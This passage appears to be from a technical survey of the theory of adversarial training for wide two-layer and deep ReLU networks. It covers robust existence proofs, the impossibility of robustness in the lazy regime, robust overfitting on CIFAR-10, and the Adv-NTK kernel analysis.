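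If the average squared error is below that amount, no such x can exist. The proof therefore sets E proportional to ε^(d+1), which makes the width proportional to 1/ε^(d+1). This result is Corollary C.1, which no longer relies on Assumption 5.2. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the width is 10¹⁰¹ neurons, before constants that also grow exponentially with d. The number of steps grows like √m/ε, so it is above 10⁵¹ in the same example.

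The exponent comes from converting an average error to a worst-case error. Step 3 of the general proof bounds the worst-case error directly and loses only a factor of √d, but it needs a bounded rule v, and the RKHS norm controls only the average length of v. Even with a better conversion, the norm would still be large. Gao and colleagues believe that the R needed in reality is much smaller than the theorem requires, and suggest that a proof could exploit the low intrinsic dimension of real data.

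### Separated data and a function that is flat on each ball

Zhang and colleagues' robust function is a sum of n terms, one for each training point. Each term depends only on the inner product between the input and that point, so they avoid general functions of d variables.

The construction needs the training points to be far apart relative to the perturbation radius ρ. A training set is γ-separable if every two inputs are at least δ apart and

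γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ)

A positive γ requires δ > 2ρ, so the balls cannot touch. The condition applies regardless of labels, so it is stricter than Gao and colleagues' requirement. Two nearly identical photographs of the same cat violate it, although a network could safely give the same output on both balls.

All inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate of 1/2, which the attacker cannot change. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their inner product, so their distance determines their inner product. Let x′ be an attacked version of x_i.

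- It is within ρ of x_i, so x_i·x′ ≥ 1 − ρ²/2.
- It is at least δ − ρ from every other training point, so x_j·x′ ≤ 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2.

The gap between these two bounds is δ(δ − 2ρ)/2, which is at least γ/2. For δ = 1.22 and ρ = 0.05, a perturbed point's inner product with its original is at least 0.999, and its inner product with any other training point is at most about 0.31.

A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 0.31 and 0.999 would therefore tell the balls apart perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a polynomial q that is within ε/(3n) of 1 above the gap and within ε/(3n) of 0 below it, and define

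f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x)

At any x′ in the ball around x_i, the i-th term of f* is within ε/(3n) of y_i, and each of the other n − 1 terms is at most ε/(3n) in size, so f*(x′) is within ε/3 of y_i. The attacker can change all n inner products, but each stays on the same flat part of q throughout the ball, so f* is nearly constant there. For example, with two training points labelled +1 and −1 and ε = 0.3, each term has an error of at most 0.05, and f* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 on the whole ball around the first point.

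### Building the polynomial

The inside of the gap is the only place where q may be far from both 0 and 1, so a narrow gap forces a steep rise, which takes a high degree. Zhang and colleagues start from the sign function, which is −1 for negative z and +1 for positive z, and then shift and rescale it. It can be written as

sgn(z) = z/√(z²) = z · (1 − (1 − z²))^(−1/2)

and the last factor expands into a series in powers of 1 − z². If |z| is at least η, the powers shrink at least as fast as (1 − η²)^k, and about (1/η²) ln(2/ε₁) terms bring the error below ε₁. Here η = γ/8 because of the rescaling. With γ = 1.38 and an error of 0.1/(3 · 50,000), this takes about 500 terms, and the polynomial has degree about 1,000.

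A second step lowers the degree. Any power z^s is an average of Chebyshev polynomials T_j(z), a standard family in which T_j has degree j. The index j is distributed like the end point of a random walk with s steps of ±1. Such a walk rarely ends more than a few multiples of √s from zero, so the proof can drop the terms of higher degree at little cost. The degree then scales like 1/η instead of 1/η², and the final bound is

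D = (24/γ) ln(48n/ε)

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on approximation theory that gives a nearly matching lower bound on the degree, so a better polynomial would not remove the 1/γ.

### From the polynomial to a network

The next step is to approximate f* with a linearized network. Zhang and colleagues do this with a lemma by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang. For any polynomial q and any training point x_i, there is a bounded function h of a neuron's starting weights such that, if each neuron contributes h when it is on for the input x and zero when it is off, the average contribution over random neurons is close to q(x_i·x).

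The construction divides the network's m neurons into n groups of about m/n, and group i copies the term y_i q(x_i·x). The construction changes only each neuron's weight on the last input coordinate. That coordinate is 1/2 for every allowed input, so the change adds a fixed amount to the output whenever the neuron is on. The attacker can perturb the other coordinates, but this affects the added amounts only by changing which neurons are on.

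At a fixed input, the average over a group of random neurons is almost always close to its expected value. A union bound over a grid of inputs extends this to all inputs at once, as in the proof that the real network stays close to its linearization. The group size must be of order d times the square of the largest value of h, divided by the square of the allowed error. The required width depends on d only through polynomial factors like this one, because f* is built from functions of one variable and its complexity does not depend on d.

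The output weights in this network are ±1/m^{1/3}, so each neuron moves by at most order n·max|h|/m^{2/3}. This means R in the regret theorem is of order n·max|h|. The real network differs from the linearized one by at most order R²/m^{1/6}, which is below ε/3 when m is large enough. The polynomial, the linearized network and the real network each add an error of at most ε/3, so the worst-case robust loss is at most ε.

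The size of h depends on the coefficients of q, which the proof bounds by a constant times 2^{6D}/γ. Inserting D gives

2^{6D} = (48n/ε)^{c/γ}, with c ≈ 100

so the bounds on R and on the width are polynomial in (n/ε)^{1/γ}. The existence theorem (their Theorem 5.3) therefore holds for every width above some poly(d, (n/ε)^{1/γ}). Together with the regret bound it gives their main result, Theorem 4.1. From a random start, ordinary adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network of that width reaches surrogate loss at most ε within order R²/ε² steps, with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})).

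### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Points drawn at random from the allowed inputs are about √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 apart in high dimension, and Zhang and colleagues take 1/20 as a typical upper limit for ρ in practice. This gives γ ≈ 1.38. For n = 50,000 training points and ε = 0.1,

D = (24/1.38) · ln(48 · 50,000/0.1) ≈ 17.4 · 17.0 ≈ 296

and the coefficient bound 2^{6D} is 2¹⁷⁷⁶, or about 10⁵³⁵. If R were that large, the regret theorem's condition m ≥ (R²/ε)²⁴ would call for a width with more than 25,000 digits.

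The number 10⁵³⁵ is a bound used in the proof, not an estimate of the width a network needs, and it is looser than necessary. By an inequality of V. A. Markov, a polynomial of degree D that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] cannot have coefficients larger than those of Chebyshev polynomials, which are below 2.42^D. For D = 296 that is about 10¹¹³, which is hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller but still far too large for a real network. The theorem does not predict a usable width, but it shows that the width can depend polynomially on n, d and 1/ε when γ is a constant, which Gao and colleagues' bound for the quadratic ReLU does not allow.

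The dependence on γ is exponential, and Zhang and colleagues call this the main limitation of their result. If the closest two points are 0.5 apart, then γ = 0.2, the exponent c/γ rises from about 72 to 500, and the coefficient bound exceeds 10³⁶⁰⁰. The dependence remains exponential even without an attacker. With ρ = 0 and δ = 0.5, γ is only 0.25, although ordinary training needs a width only polynomial in 1/δ. They regard this as a gap in their construction and suspect that closing it requires a better understanding of what overparameterized networks can express.

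### Are real images separated?

To check the condition, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the whole training set. They concluded that probably only a very small fraction of the images have very close neighbours. The distances in their histogram are at most about 1.2, so real images are generally closer together than random points, and γ is smaller than in the example above.

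The theorem requires every pair of points to be separated, and a sample of 500 cannot establish that. If 50 of the 50,000 images had near-duplicates, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues handle close points by leaving them out of the training set and counting them as errors. Leaving out 1% of the images would raise the share of training points that an attack can misclassify by at most one percentage point. The check and the theorem also cover only Euclidean distance, whereas many attacks on images limit the change to each pixel separately.

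### Later work

Li and Telgarsky drop the separation condition in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023). They study two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss and allow noisy labels and overlapping balls. There may then be no function with a robust loss near zero, so they compare the network's robust loss with the lowest expected robust loss any function can reach on the data distribution. They take a continuous function close to that optimum, approximate it with an infinitely wide network whose neurons follow a bounded rule, and sample a finite network from it. This is essentially Gao and colleagues' method with a universal approximation theorem in place of Assumption 5.2.

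The resulting width is of order R⁸/ε⁸ up to logarithmic factors, where R bounds the length of the rule's vectors. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶. R is again finite but unspecified, so the result covers far more data than Zhang and colleagues' theorem but is less specific about how large the network must be. Li and Telgarsky also assume that training uses an exact worst-case attack. They criticize Gao and colleagues' proof for not handling perturbations that stay constant in size as the width grows, but Theorem 5.2 takes the perturbation sets as given and does not shrink them.

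Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm*, repeat Zhang and colleagues' existence proof for a ReLU that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. The required width is still poly(d, (n/ε)^{1/γ}). They aim to reduce the computation in each training step by using only the active neurons. They bound the number of these neurons by 2m·exp(−R²/(4m^{1/5})), which is far below m only if R² is well above m^{1/5}. The error of their linear approximation is of order R²/m^{1/10}, which is small only if R² is well below m^{1/10}. These conditions conflict, so the computational saving does not seem to apply to the networks covered by the convergence proof.

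All of these existence proofs at finite width are for two-layer networks. Gao and colleagues (2019) prove convergence for deep ReLU networks, but only relative to L_rob(W*). They justify restricting the existence proof to two layers by noting that a deep network contains a two-layer network. That settles what deep networks can express in general, but not what they can express while every layer stays within R/√m of its random start. The Sobolev result covers deep networks near their start, but only at infinite width. A proof for deep networks of finite width would also need a sampling step like step 3 above, but through several random layers. Zhang and colleagues list the multi-layer case as the natural next step.

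## Whether networks in the lazy regime can be robust on new inputs

A network can fit the whole ball around every training point and still fail on attacked versions of new inputs. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger negative result for the lazy regime. In high dimensions, an attacker can use one small gradient step on the input to fool every two-layer ReLU network near an ordinary random start. The result covers training points as well as new inputs, so it also seems to contradict the existence proofs of the previous section.

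### One gradient step

The network is the two-layer ReLU network from before, with standard Gaussian starting weights, random output signs and a factor 1/√m. The region consists of all networks in which every neuron's weights lie within C₀/√m of their starting values, for some constant C₀. For any input x of length 1 fixed before the random weights are drawn, with probability at least 1 − γ, the outputs of all networks in the region simultaneously change sign between x and x + η∇f(x), where ∇f is now the gradient with respect to the input. The step has length of order 1/√d. The theorem holds for all weights in the region, so it applies whether ordinary or adversarial training produced them.

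The attack works because the output is of ordinary size but changes very steeply with the input. At initialization, the input gradient is a sum of about m/2 random Gaussian vectors divided by √m, so its length is about √(d/2). For d = 784 that is 19.8, so moving x by 0.05 against the gradient lowers the output by about 1. For d = 1,000,000, a move of 0.0014 has the same effect. The proof uses three estimates to show that training inside the region cannot remove this slope.

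1. The output at x is at most 2√(ln(2/γ)) + C₀ in size. The first part bounds the starting output. The second holds because each of the m neurons changes its contribution by at most C₀/√m, and the factor 1/√m turns the total into C₀.
2. The input gradient at x has length at least √d/4. Moving the neurons changes the gradient directly by at most C₀. It also switches some neurons on or off, but at most about C₀√m of them. With m = 1,000,000, C₀ = 10 and γ = 0.01, about 1.2% of the neurons can switch, and these account for a change of about 0.11√d.
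3. The gradient hardly changes within a distance of order 1/√d from x. For a move of 0.05 in a fixed direction, about 1.6% of the neurons switch, which changes a gradient of length 19.8 by about 3.5. A grid argument like the one in the convergence proofs extends the bound to all directions.

Suppose f(x) > 0 and the input moves a distance 4f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ against the gradient. If the gradient were constant, the output would fall by 4f(x). If the gradient changes by at most half its initial length along the step, this reduces that drop by at most 2f(x), so the final output is at most −f(x).

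The bound on robust test error follows by averaging. An input is resistant if the attack there fails against at least one network in the region. Each input is resistant with probability at most γ, so the expected share of resistant inputs is at most γ. By Markov's inequality, this share is at most 0.1 with probability at least 1 − 10γ, and then every network in the region has robust test error at least 0.9 for a perturbation radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

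This holds for any data distribution on the sphere, including one that picks a training point at random, as long as the training points do not depend on the starting weights. In that case, at least 90% of the training points have a misclassified point nearby. With labels ±1 and the loss |f − y|, the worst-case robust loss L_rob is at least 0.9 everywhere in the region, compared with 1 for a network that outputs zero everywhere.

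### The dimension the theorem needs

The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), where d is the number of inputs. If the unspecified constants are set to one, no width meets both limits for d = 784, because the lower limit is 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141. The upper limit reaches the lower one only near d = 3 million, the number of inputs in a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the required width there is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

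The main term in the proof's bound on the gradient's change is about 9√d · (ln²(md) · √(ln d/d))^{1/4}. At the smallest allowed width, this term falls below √d/4, the lower bound on the gradient, only when d exceeds 10²³. The theorem is therefore asymptotic, and experiments are needed to determine whether it describes networks of realistic size.

### Experiments on two digits

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, using 12,665 training and 2,115 test images. They varied the input dimension d from 25 to 784 by shrinking the images. In the first experiment they used ordinary training and stopped if any neuron moved farther than C₀/√m, with C₀ between 10 and 40. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The input gradient grew roughly like √d, and the smallest gradient step that changed the prediction shrank like 1/√d, as the theorem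 predicts. This step was larger for larger C₀.

In the second experiment they adversarially trained networks with PGD on images scaled to length 1, and whenever a neuron moved past the distance limit, they returned it to the limit. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, the networks were robust on test images up to a perturbation radius of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 at d = 784. At slightly larger radii their robust accuracy fell to zero.

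They then fixed d = 784 and the radius at 0.2 and varied the width m and how far neurons could move. Once neurons could move a little more than 25/√m, the trained networks withstood every PGD attack on the test images. As the allowed movement shrank below that, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. They take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

However, the threshold has the form C₀/√m, with C₀ = 25. With 1,000 neurons it is 0.79, while a neuron's starting weight vector has length about 28. In wider networks the threshold is even smaller. The experiment shows that C₀ = 10 is too small for this radius and dimension, but robustness returned before any neuron had moved more than 3% of its starting length.

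### The charge against Assumption 5.2

The existence theorem of Gao and colleagues assumes that the kernel's function space contains a robust function (Assumption 5.2). Wang and colleagues write that their own result may mean this assumption is incorrect, if one ignores some possibly unimportant differences between the two settings, such as the tied output weights that Gao and colleagues use.

The tied weights pair each neuron with a copy of opposite sign, so the network's output at initialization is zero at every input. Its input gradient is therefore also zero everywhere, and the second estimate in the impossibility proof fails at the first step.

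Zhang and colleagues' starting function is small even though they don't pair their neurons. The output weights have size m^{−1/3} and the hidden weights about m^{−1/2}, so the starting output is a sum of m small terms with random signs and has size about m^{−1/3}. The input gradient also shrinks as m^{−1/3}.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues (two layers) | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
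| Typical starting output | 0.71 | 0 | m^{−1/3} |
| Length of starting input gradient | 0.71√d | 0 | 0.71√d · m^{−1/3} |
| Allowed movement | C₀/√m per neuron | R for all neurons together | R/m^{2/3} per neuron |
| Size of the allowed region | C₀ is constant | R depends on the data, the balls and ε | R is polynomial in (n/ε)^{1/γ}, where γ is the separation |

A small example isolates the effect of the starting function. Take two training points z₁ and z₂ of length 1 at right angles, with labels +1 and −1 and a perturbation radius of 0.2. Start from paired neurons, and move neuron r by (2a_r/√m) times a vector that adds z₁ if the neuron is on at z₁ and subtracts z₂ if it is on at z₂. No neuron moves more than 2.83/√m. By the rule for kernel functions in the previous section, a very wide network then outputs

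f(x) = 2K(x, z₁) − 2K(x, z₂)

which is 1 at z₁ and −1 at z₂. The attacker's best move from z₁ is toward z₂, and with a radius of 0.2 it lowers the output to 0.80. The calculation involves only the angles between the inputs, so it gives the same answer in every dimension. If each class is a cluster of radius 0.1 around its centre, the network also has zero robust test error against attacks of radius 0.1. A constant C₀ of 3 is therefore enough for robustness on new inputs, on easy data and from a paired start.

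Applying the same movements to an unpaired start gives the same function plus the random starting function, whose slope is about 0.71√d. An attack of radius 0.2 can lower the starting function by about 4 at d = 784 and by about 140 at d = 1,000,000, both far more than 0.80.

The attacker's advantage disappears again if the movements are larger. Multiplying them all by 5 raises the output on the ball to about 4, which roughly matches what the attacker can take away at d = 784. This corresponds to C₀ ≈ 14, against the measured threshold of 25 for the two digits. The same estimate with C₀ = 10 puts the largest safe radius at 0.15, where the experiment found 0.18. The agreement is rough, since the digits are not at right angles and 1,000 neurons are too few for the linear approximation. It suggests that a larger C₀ helps because the learned function has to outweigh the starting function. For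 a fixed radius, the required C₀ then grows like √d, whereas the theorem holds C₀ fixed while d increases. (Outweighing the start in this way requires large outputs. That suits a loss like the logistic loss, but not |f − y|, which penalizes outputs far from ±1.)

The small initialization of Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. If the biases count as weights on an extra constant input, their network is m^{−1/3} times a network with the scaling of Wang and colleagues, in which each neuron has moved by up to R/m^{1/6}. The factor m^{−1/3} is positive, so it doesn't change any prediction. In the impossibility theorem's notation, C₀ = R·m^{1/3}, which is 10,000 for R = 1 and a trillion neurons. The theorem doesn't cover a C₀ that increases with the width.

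Even without any attack, a constant C₀ is restrictive. For n random inputs with random labels, in a dimension far above n, the tangent kernel matrix is close to half the identity, and the smallest weight change that fits the labels has total length about √(2n). For n = 1,000 this is about 45, so some neurons must move at least 45/√m. Wang and colleagues describe movement of order 1/√m as exactly the tangent-kernel regime of earlier work, but in those earlier proofs the constant in front of 1/√m depends on the number of training points.

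So the theorems are compatible, and Assumption 5.2 still stands because it doesn't involve the random start. This reconciliation is a calculation from the stated theorems, not a published result. The nearest published statement seems to be a remark in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) that earlier work had shown a zero starting output to be necessary for robustness after lazy training. The example above suggests that a small enough start, or a large enough movement, also works.

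The objection is stronger against the convergence theorem for deep networks. Gao and colleagues initialize these networks with ordinary Gaussian weights without pairing, and the initial output is of order 1 with an input gradient of order √d. No existence proof covers that case, so L_rob(W*) could well be large if R is small.

### What training leaves of the starting function

Linearized training with squared loss has an explicit solution. If f₀ is the starting function, training on inputs X with labels y ends at

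f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where K(X, X) is the kernel matrix on the training inputs and K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each of them. The added term corrects f₀ exactly at the training points. Elsewhere it is only a weighted sum of n kernel functions. With n random inputs, the slope of this sum is of order √n, so if n is far below d it cannot cancel a slope of 0.71√d. The trained network gives the right answers at the training points and keeps most of the starting function's sensitivity around them.

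Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, studied the case of unlimited training data. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a quadratic function xᵀBx plus a constant, the activation is quadratic, and the width grows in proportion to the dimension. They measure a network's sensitivity by the average squared length of its input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target.

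They find that without the starting function, the linearized network is never more sensitive than the target. When B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the network's test error (as a fraction of the error of always outputting zero) and its sensitivity add up to 1. A network is less sensitive than the target only because it has not fully learned the target. Linearization alone therefore does not make a network fragile in this model.

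In their Theorem 6.2, adding the starting function back leaves the test error unchanged but increases the sensitivity by exactly that of the untrained network. With d = 450, the increase is about 1 if the target is large compared with the starting weights, and about 450 if the two are of similar size. They conclude that a badly scaled random start can make lazy networks much less robust.

The two halves of this theorem seem inconsistent when the width is at least d. The test error is then zero by their formula, so the network equals the target and must have the same gradient. More generally, for quadratic functions of Gaussian inputs, a relative test error of e limits the relative sensitivity to at most (1 + √e)², which is 1.21 for e = 0.01. The linearized network can also represent its own starting function, so training to the optimum on unlimited data should cancel that function completely.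 Dohmatob and Bietti report that simulations match their formulas, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

Their appendix has a result for training only the output layer that does fit this reasoning. In that setting, the random initialization has no effect if training reaches the optimum. If training stops early, which they model with a penalty on the weight change, the initialization increases both the test error and the sensitivity. The scale of the initialization therefore matters when the data are limited or training stops early, and both are normal in practice.

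### Ordinary training from a zero start

Bombari and colleagues examine how robust a network with a zero start is on new inputs when the data are limited. They consider ordinary training without an attack, and the solution that fits all N training labels with the smallest weight change. They measure sensitivity at a test input z by S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖. A perturbation of 1% of the input's length can change the output by about 0.01·S(z), so a robust model needs an S(z) that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. For the untrained network of Wang and colleagues, S is about 0.71√d.

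They start with random features, a two-layer network that keeps its hidden weights at their random values and trains only the output weights, starting from zero. They prove that S(z) is at least of order N^{1/6}, however wide the network is, if the labels contain noise, the activation's slope has a non-zero average under a Gaussian input, and the dimension d is large enough that N is well below d^{3/2}. Fitting the noise forces the function to bend between training points, and extra width does not remove the bending. A zero starting output is therefore not enough by itself to make the network robust.

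The second model is the linearized network in which the hidden weights change. It has k neurons paired with k copies of opposite sign, for p = 2kd parameters. If the activation is even, meaning σ(−z) = σ(z), they prove that for N up to order k

S(z) is at most of order log k · √(Nd/p)

Up to the logarithm, this matches a lower bound that Bubeck and Sellke proved for every kind of model that fits noisy data. When k is well above N, the bound on S(z) stays small. Bombari and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a real two-layer network reaches a similar solution if the initialization is suitably rescaled, so lazy networks can be robust on new inputs.

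The theorem's conditions are narrow, though. It also requires k to be at most of order d, so low sensitivity requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images and 784 dimensions. The ReLU is not an even function, and this symmetry mattered in their simulations. With d = 1,000 and between 400 and 1,600 training points, sensitivity kept falling with width for the activation z², but for tanh, which is not even, it levelled off about ten times higher. Pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference. The authors conjecture that the symmetry may be essential. A zero start also doesn't help when the obstacle is the kernel's own functions, as in a lower bound by Allen-Zhu and Li for kernel methods on sparse data.

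### Width, depth and the scale of the start

The scale of the starting weights also explains some apparently conflicting results on whether larger networks are more robust. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds for ReLU networks with L layers of width m under three common ways of drawing the starting weights. The bounds are on the average change in output under a random perturbation instead of an attack. In the lazy regime they also average over the starting weights, so they mostly describe the function the network computes before training.

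With the scaling common in tangent-kernel theory and a single output, their bound is of order

√(L³m) · exp(−m/L³) + 1

per unit of perturbation radius. The first term rises with width in narrow networks and then vanishes, which leaves a constant. The same calculation with He initialization, a standard choice in practice, gives a limit of order 1/√d. LeCun initialization uses weights with half the variance, which multiplies the bound by 0.71 for every layer beyond the second. A ten-layer network gains a factor of 16 in this way. The reason is that each layer halves the energy of the signal, so the starting function fades with depth, and the authors note that this also makes deep networks hard to train.

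The constant limit is consistent with the impossibility theorem because a gradient of length √d has a component of only about 1 in a typical random direction. At d = 784, a perturbation along the gradient changes the output about 35 times as much as the average random perturbation of the same radius. A network can therefore look stable under random noise even though a single gradient step changes its prediction. Bombari and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of perturbation and call robustness to random ones a weaker notion.

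Zhu and colleagues also compared lazy training with training from much smaller initial weights, which have standard deviation 1/m² and move far relative to their initial size. On MNIST, two-layer networks trained from the smaller weights were considerably less sensitive to random perturbations, and their sensitivity fell as the width grew. The theory for these networks covers only early training. The comparison is consistent with the function at initialization being a main source of sensitivity, but it included no adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show that networks trained this way can withstand them.

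## What happens when training continues

The convergence theorems guarantee a low surrogate loss at some step of the run but guarantee little about later steps. In practice, the surrogate loss usually keeps falling, but after a certain point the network's robust test error often starts to rise.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, training against a 10-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although robust training loss was still falling. They named this effect robust overfitting and found it on three other image datasets.

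| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The rise on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%, when the attack had a limit on its Euclidean length instead.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A practitioner would not know the test error when choosing where to stop, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on attacked versions of them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best stopping point in hindsight. Without early stopping, weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation gave errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Gentler learning-rate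 schedules smoothed the error curve, but the error still rose. The only clear improvement on early stopping alone came from combining it with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which gave 40.2%. Wider networks reached a lower best error, but at every width the final error was much higher than the best.

These results also changed how researchers compared algorithms. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust error, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and attack reached 42.3% when Rice and colleagues used its best checkpoint.

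Robust overfitting still occurs in recent experiments. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four perturbation radii on CIFAR-10 and finds severe overfitting at 8/255 but only mild overfitting at 2/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a recent optimizer. By epochs 10–15, Muon reaches 40–44% accuracy against several types of attack at once, compared with 25–35% for standard stochastic gradient descent. Several of the Muon runs still overfit later.

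*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an exception for a bilevel version of adversarial training, in which the attack and the weight update use different objectives. The last checkpoint is about as robust as the best one. The best checkpoint is only comparable to what other methods reach with early stopping, so the advantage is not having to choose when to stop.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test inputs on which a network resists attacks at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The last checkpoint still classifies most of these inputs correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them drops sharply as the attack gets stronger. The decision boundary has moved closer to these inputs, and the paper attributes this shift to memorized noise.

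### Adversarial training as a change of speed

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, use the tangent kernel to explain why a network loses robustness it has already gained. They study fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations, trained with infinitely small steps. A hard boundary around each input complicates this analysis because the attack changes direction abruptly when it reaches the boundary, so they remove the boundary and control the strength of the attack through a learning rate.

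For a network with one output and squared loss, their argument has four steps.

1. The attack starts at x_i and moves uphill on the loss for a fixed time S. Its learning rate η_i(t) can differ between training points and change during training:

   dx/ds = η_i(t) · (f(x) − y_i) · ∇_x f(x)

2. By the chain rule, the error f(x) − y_i changes along this path at the rate η_i(t) · ‖∇_x f(x)‖² · (f(x) − y_i). This introduces a second kernel, the inner product of the network's *input* gradients at two inputs, which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularization kernel. Here only its value at x_i paired with itself matters, which is the squared length of the input gradient.

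3. In the linearized network, they hold this gradient at its value at x_i before training. Its squared length is then a constant k_i, and the attack multiplies the error at x_i by

   g_i(t) = exp(k_i η_i(t) S)

   which is at least 1.

4. The weight update responds to these enlarged errors. If u lists the outputs on the clean training inputs, K is the tangent kernel matrix on those inputs, and G(t) is the diagonal matrix of the g_i(t), then

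   du/dt = K G(t) (y − u)

Fu and Wang solve this equation and obtain, for any input x,

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) (y − f₀(X))

Here Ξ(t), called the regularization matrix, is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the integral of g_i from 0 to t. In ordinary training every g_i is 1, so Ξ(t) is t times the identity, and the rest of the formula is the same. In this model, adversarial training therefore changes only how fast the network learns each training point.

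With one training point, K is a single eigenvalue λ. If λ = 0.5, the label is 1 and the output starts at 0, then the output at that point after training for time t is 1 − exp(−0.5·g·t). The table compares ordinary training (g = 1) with an attack that triples the error (g = 3).

| Training time t | Output, ordinary training | Output, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
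| 10 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

At t = 1 the attack has doubled the output, but by t = 10 the outputs with and without it differ by less than 0.01. With many training points the exponential also vanishes, and the network approaches exactly the limit of ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting, since long adversarial training gradually turns the network into the fragile one that ordinary training would have produced. Early stopping helps because it ends training while Ξ(t) still affects the output.

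The formula implies that if every training point has the same multiplier g, adversarial training at time t gives the same network as ordinary training at time gt, so this kind of attack only has the effect of changing the stopping time. Any other difference in robustness must come from differences between the multipliers. With the paired start of Gao and colleagues, every k_i is 0, so every multiplier is 1 and adversarial training is identical to ordinary training throughout.

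### Adv-NTK

If the diagonal of Ξ(t) carries the effect of adversarial training, one could choose it directly. Fu and Wang do this in an algorithm called Adv-NTK. It treats the diagonal entries as free parameters of an infinitely wide network, starting from zero, and adjusts them to reduce the squared loss on attacked validation images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 10,000 images define the kernel predictor and 2,000 serve as validation data. They compare it with finite networks after 20,000 steps of adversarial training, and with the infinitely wide network that ordinary training would give. These are the robust test accuracies when an attack can change each pixel by 8/255:

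| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| 10 convolutional layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Adv-NTK is far more robust than the fully trained kernel predictor, and sometimes more robust than the finite network. The comparison with the deepest finite networks means little, because a network that gives the same answer for every image would match their 10.0%. On SVHN with a radius of 4/255, adversarial training of a network with three convolutional layers reached 57.1%, against 22.8% for Adv-NTK. Fu and Wang also report that Adv-NTK could not beat the best checkpoint of the finite networks, and suggest that the non-linearity of finite networks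 makes them more robust.

They take the results as support for their theory. The results support one part of it, that a kernel predictor that has only partly fitted its training data can be much more robust than one that has fitted it completely. The results are weaker evidence about what adversarial training does, because Adv-NTK tunes the diagonal on attacked images instead of deriving it from a training run. The finite networks also give only partial support for degeneration. In most runs their robust accuracy rose quickly and then declined slowly, as the theory predicts. But after 20,000 steps, more than 200 passes through the data, the network with five fully connected layers still had 21.1% robust accuracy, compared with 4.7% for the limit it should be approaching.

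### Does the conclusion depend on the approximations?

The proof of the closed-form solution has a gap. It splits training into short intervals and merges their matrix exponentials into one, which is valid only if the matrices K G(t) at different times commute. They commute if the multipliers of the training points keep the same ratios throughout training, but not in general.

The endpoint can be found without the closed form, by a short argument that is not in Fu and Wang's paper. Let e = u − y be the error vector, and suppose K has no zero eigenvalue. Since du/dt = −K G(t)e, the quantity eᵀK⁻¹e falls at the rate 2eᵀG(t)e, which is at least 2‖e‖² because every multiplier is at least 1. The errors therefore go to zero. The weights move only along the gradients ∇_W f₀(x_i), and only one point reachable in this way fits all the labels, so adversarial and ordinary training both end there.

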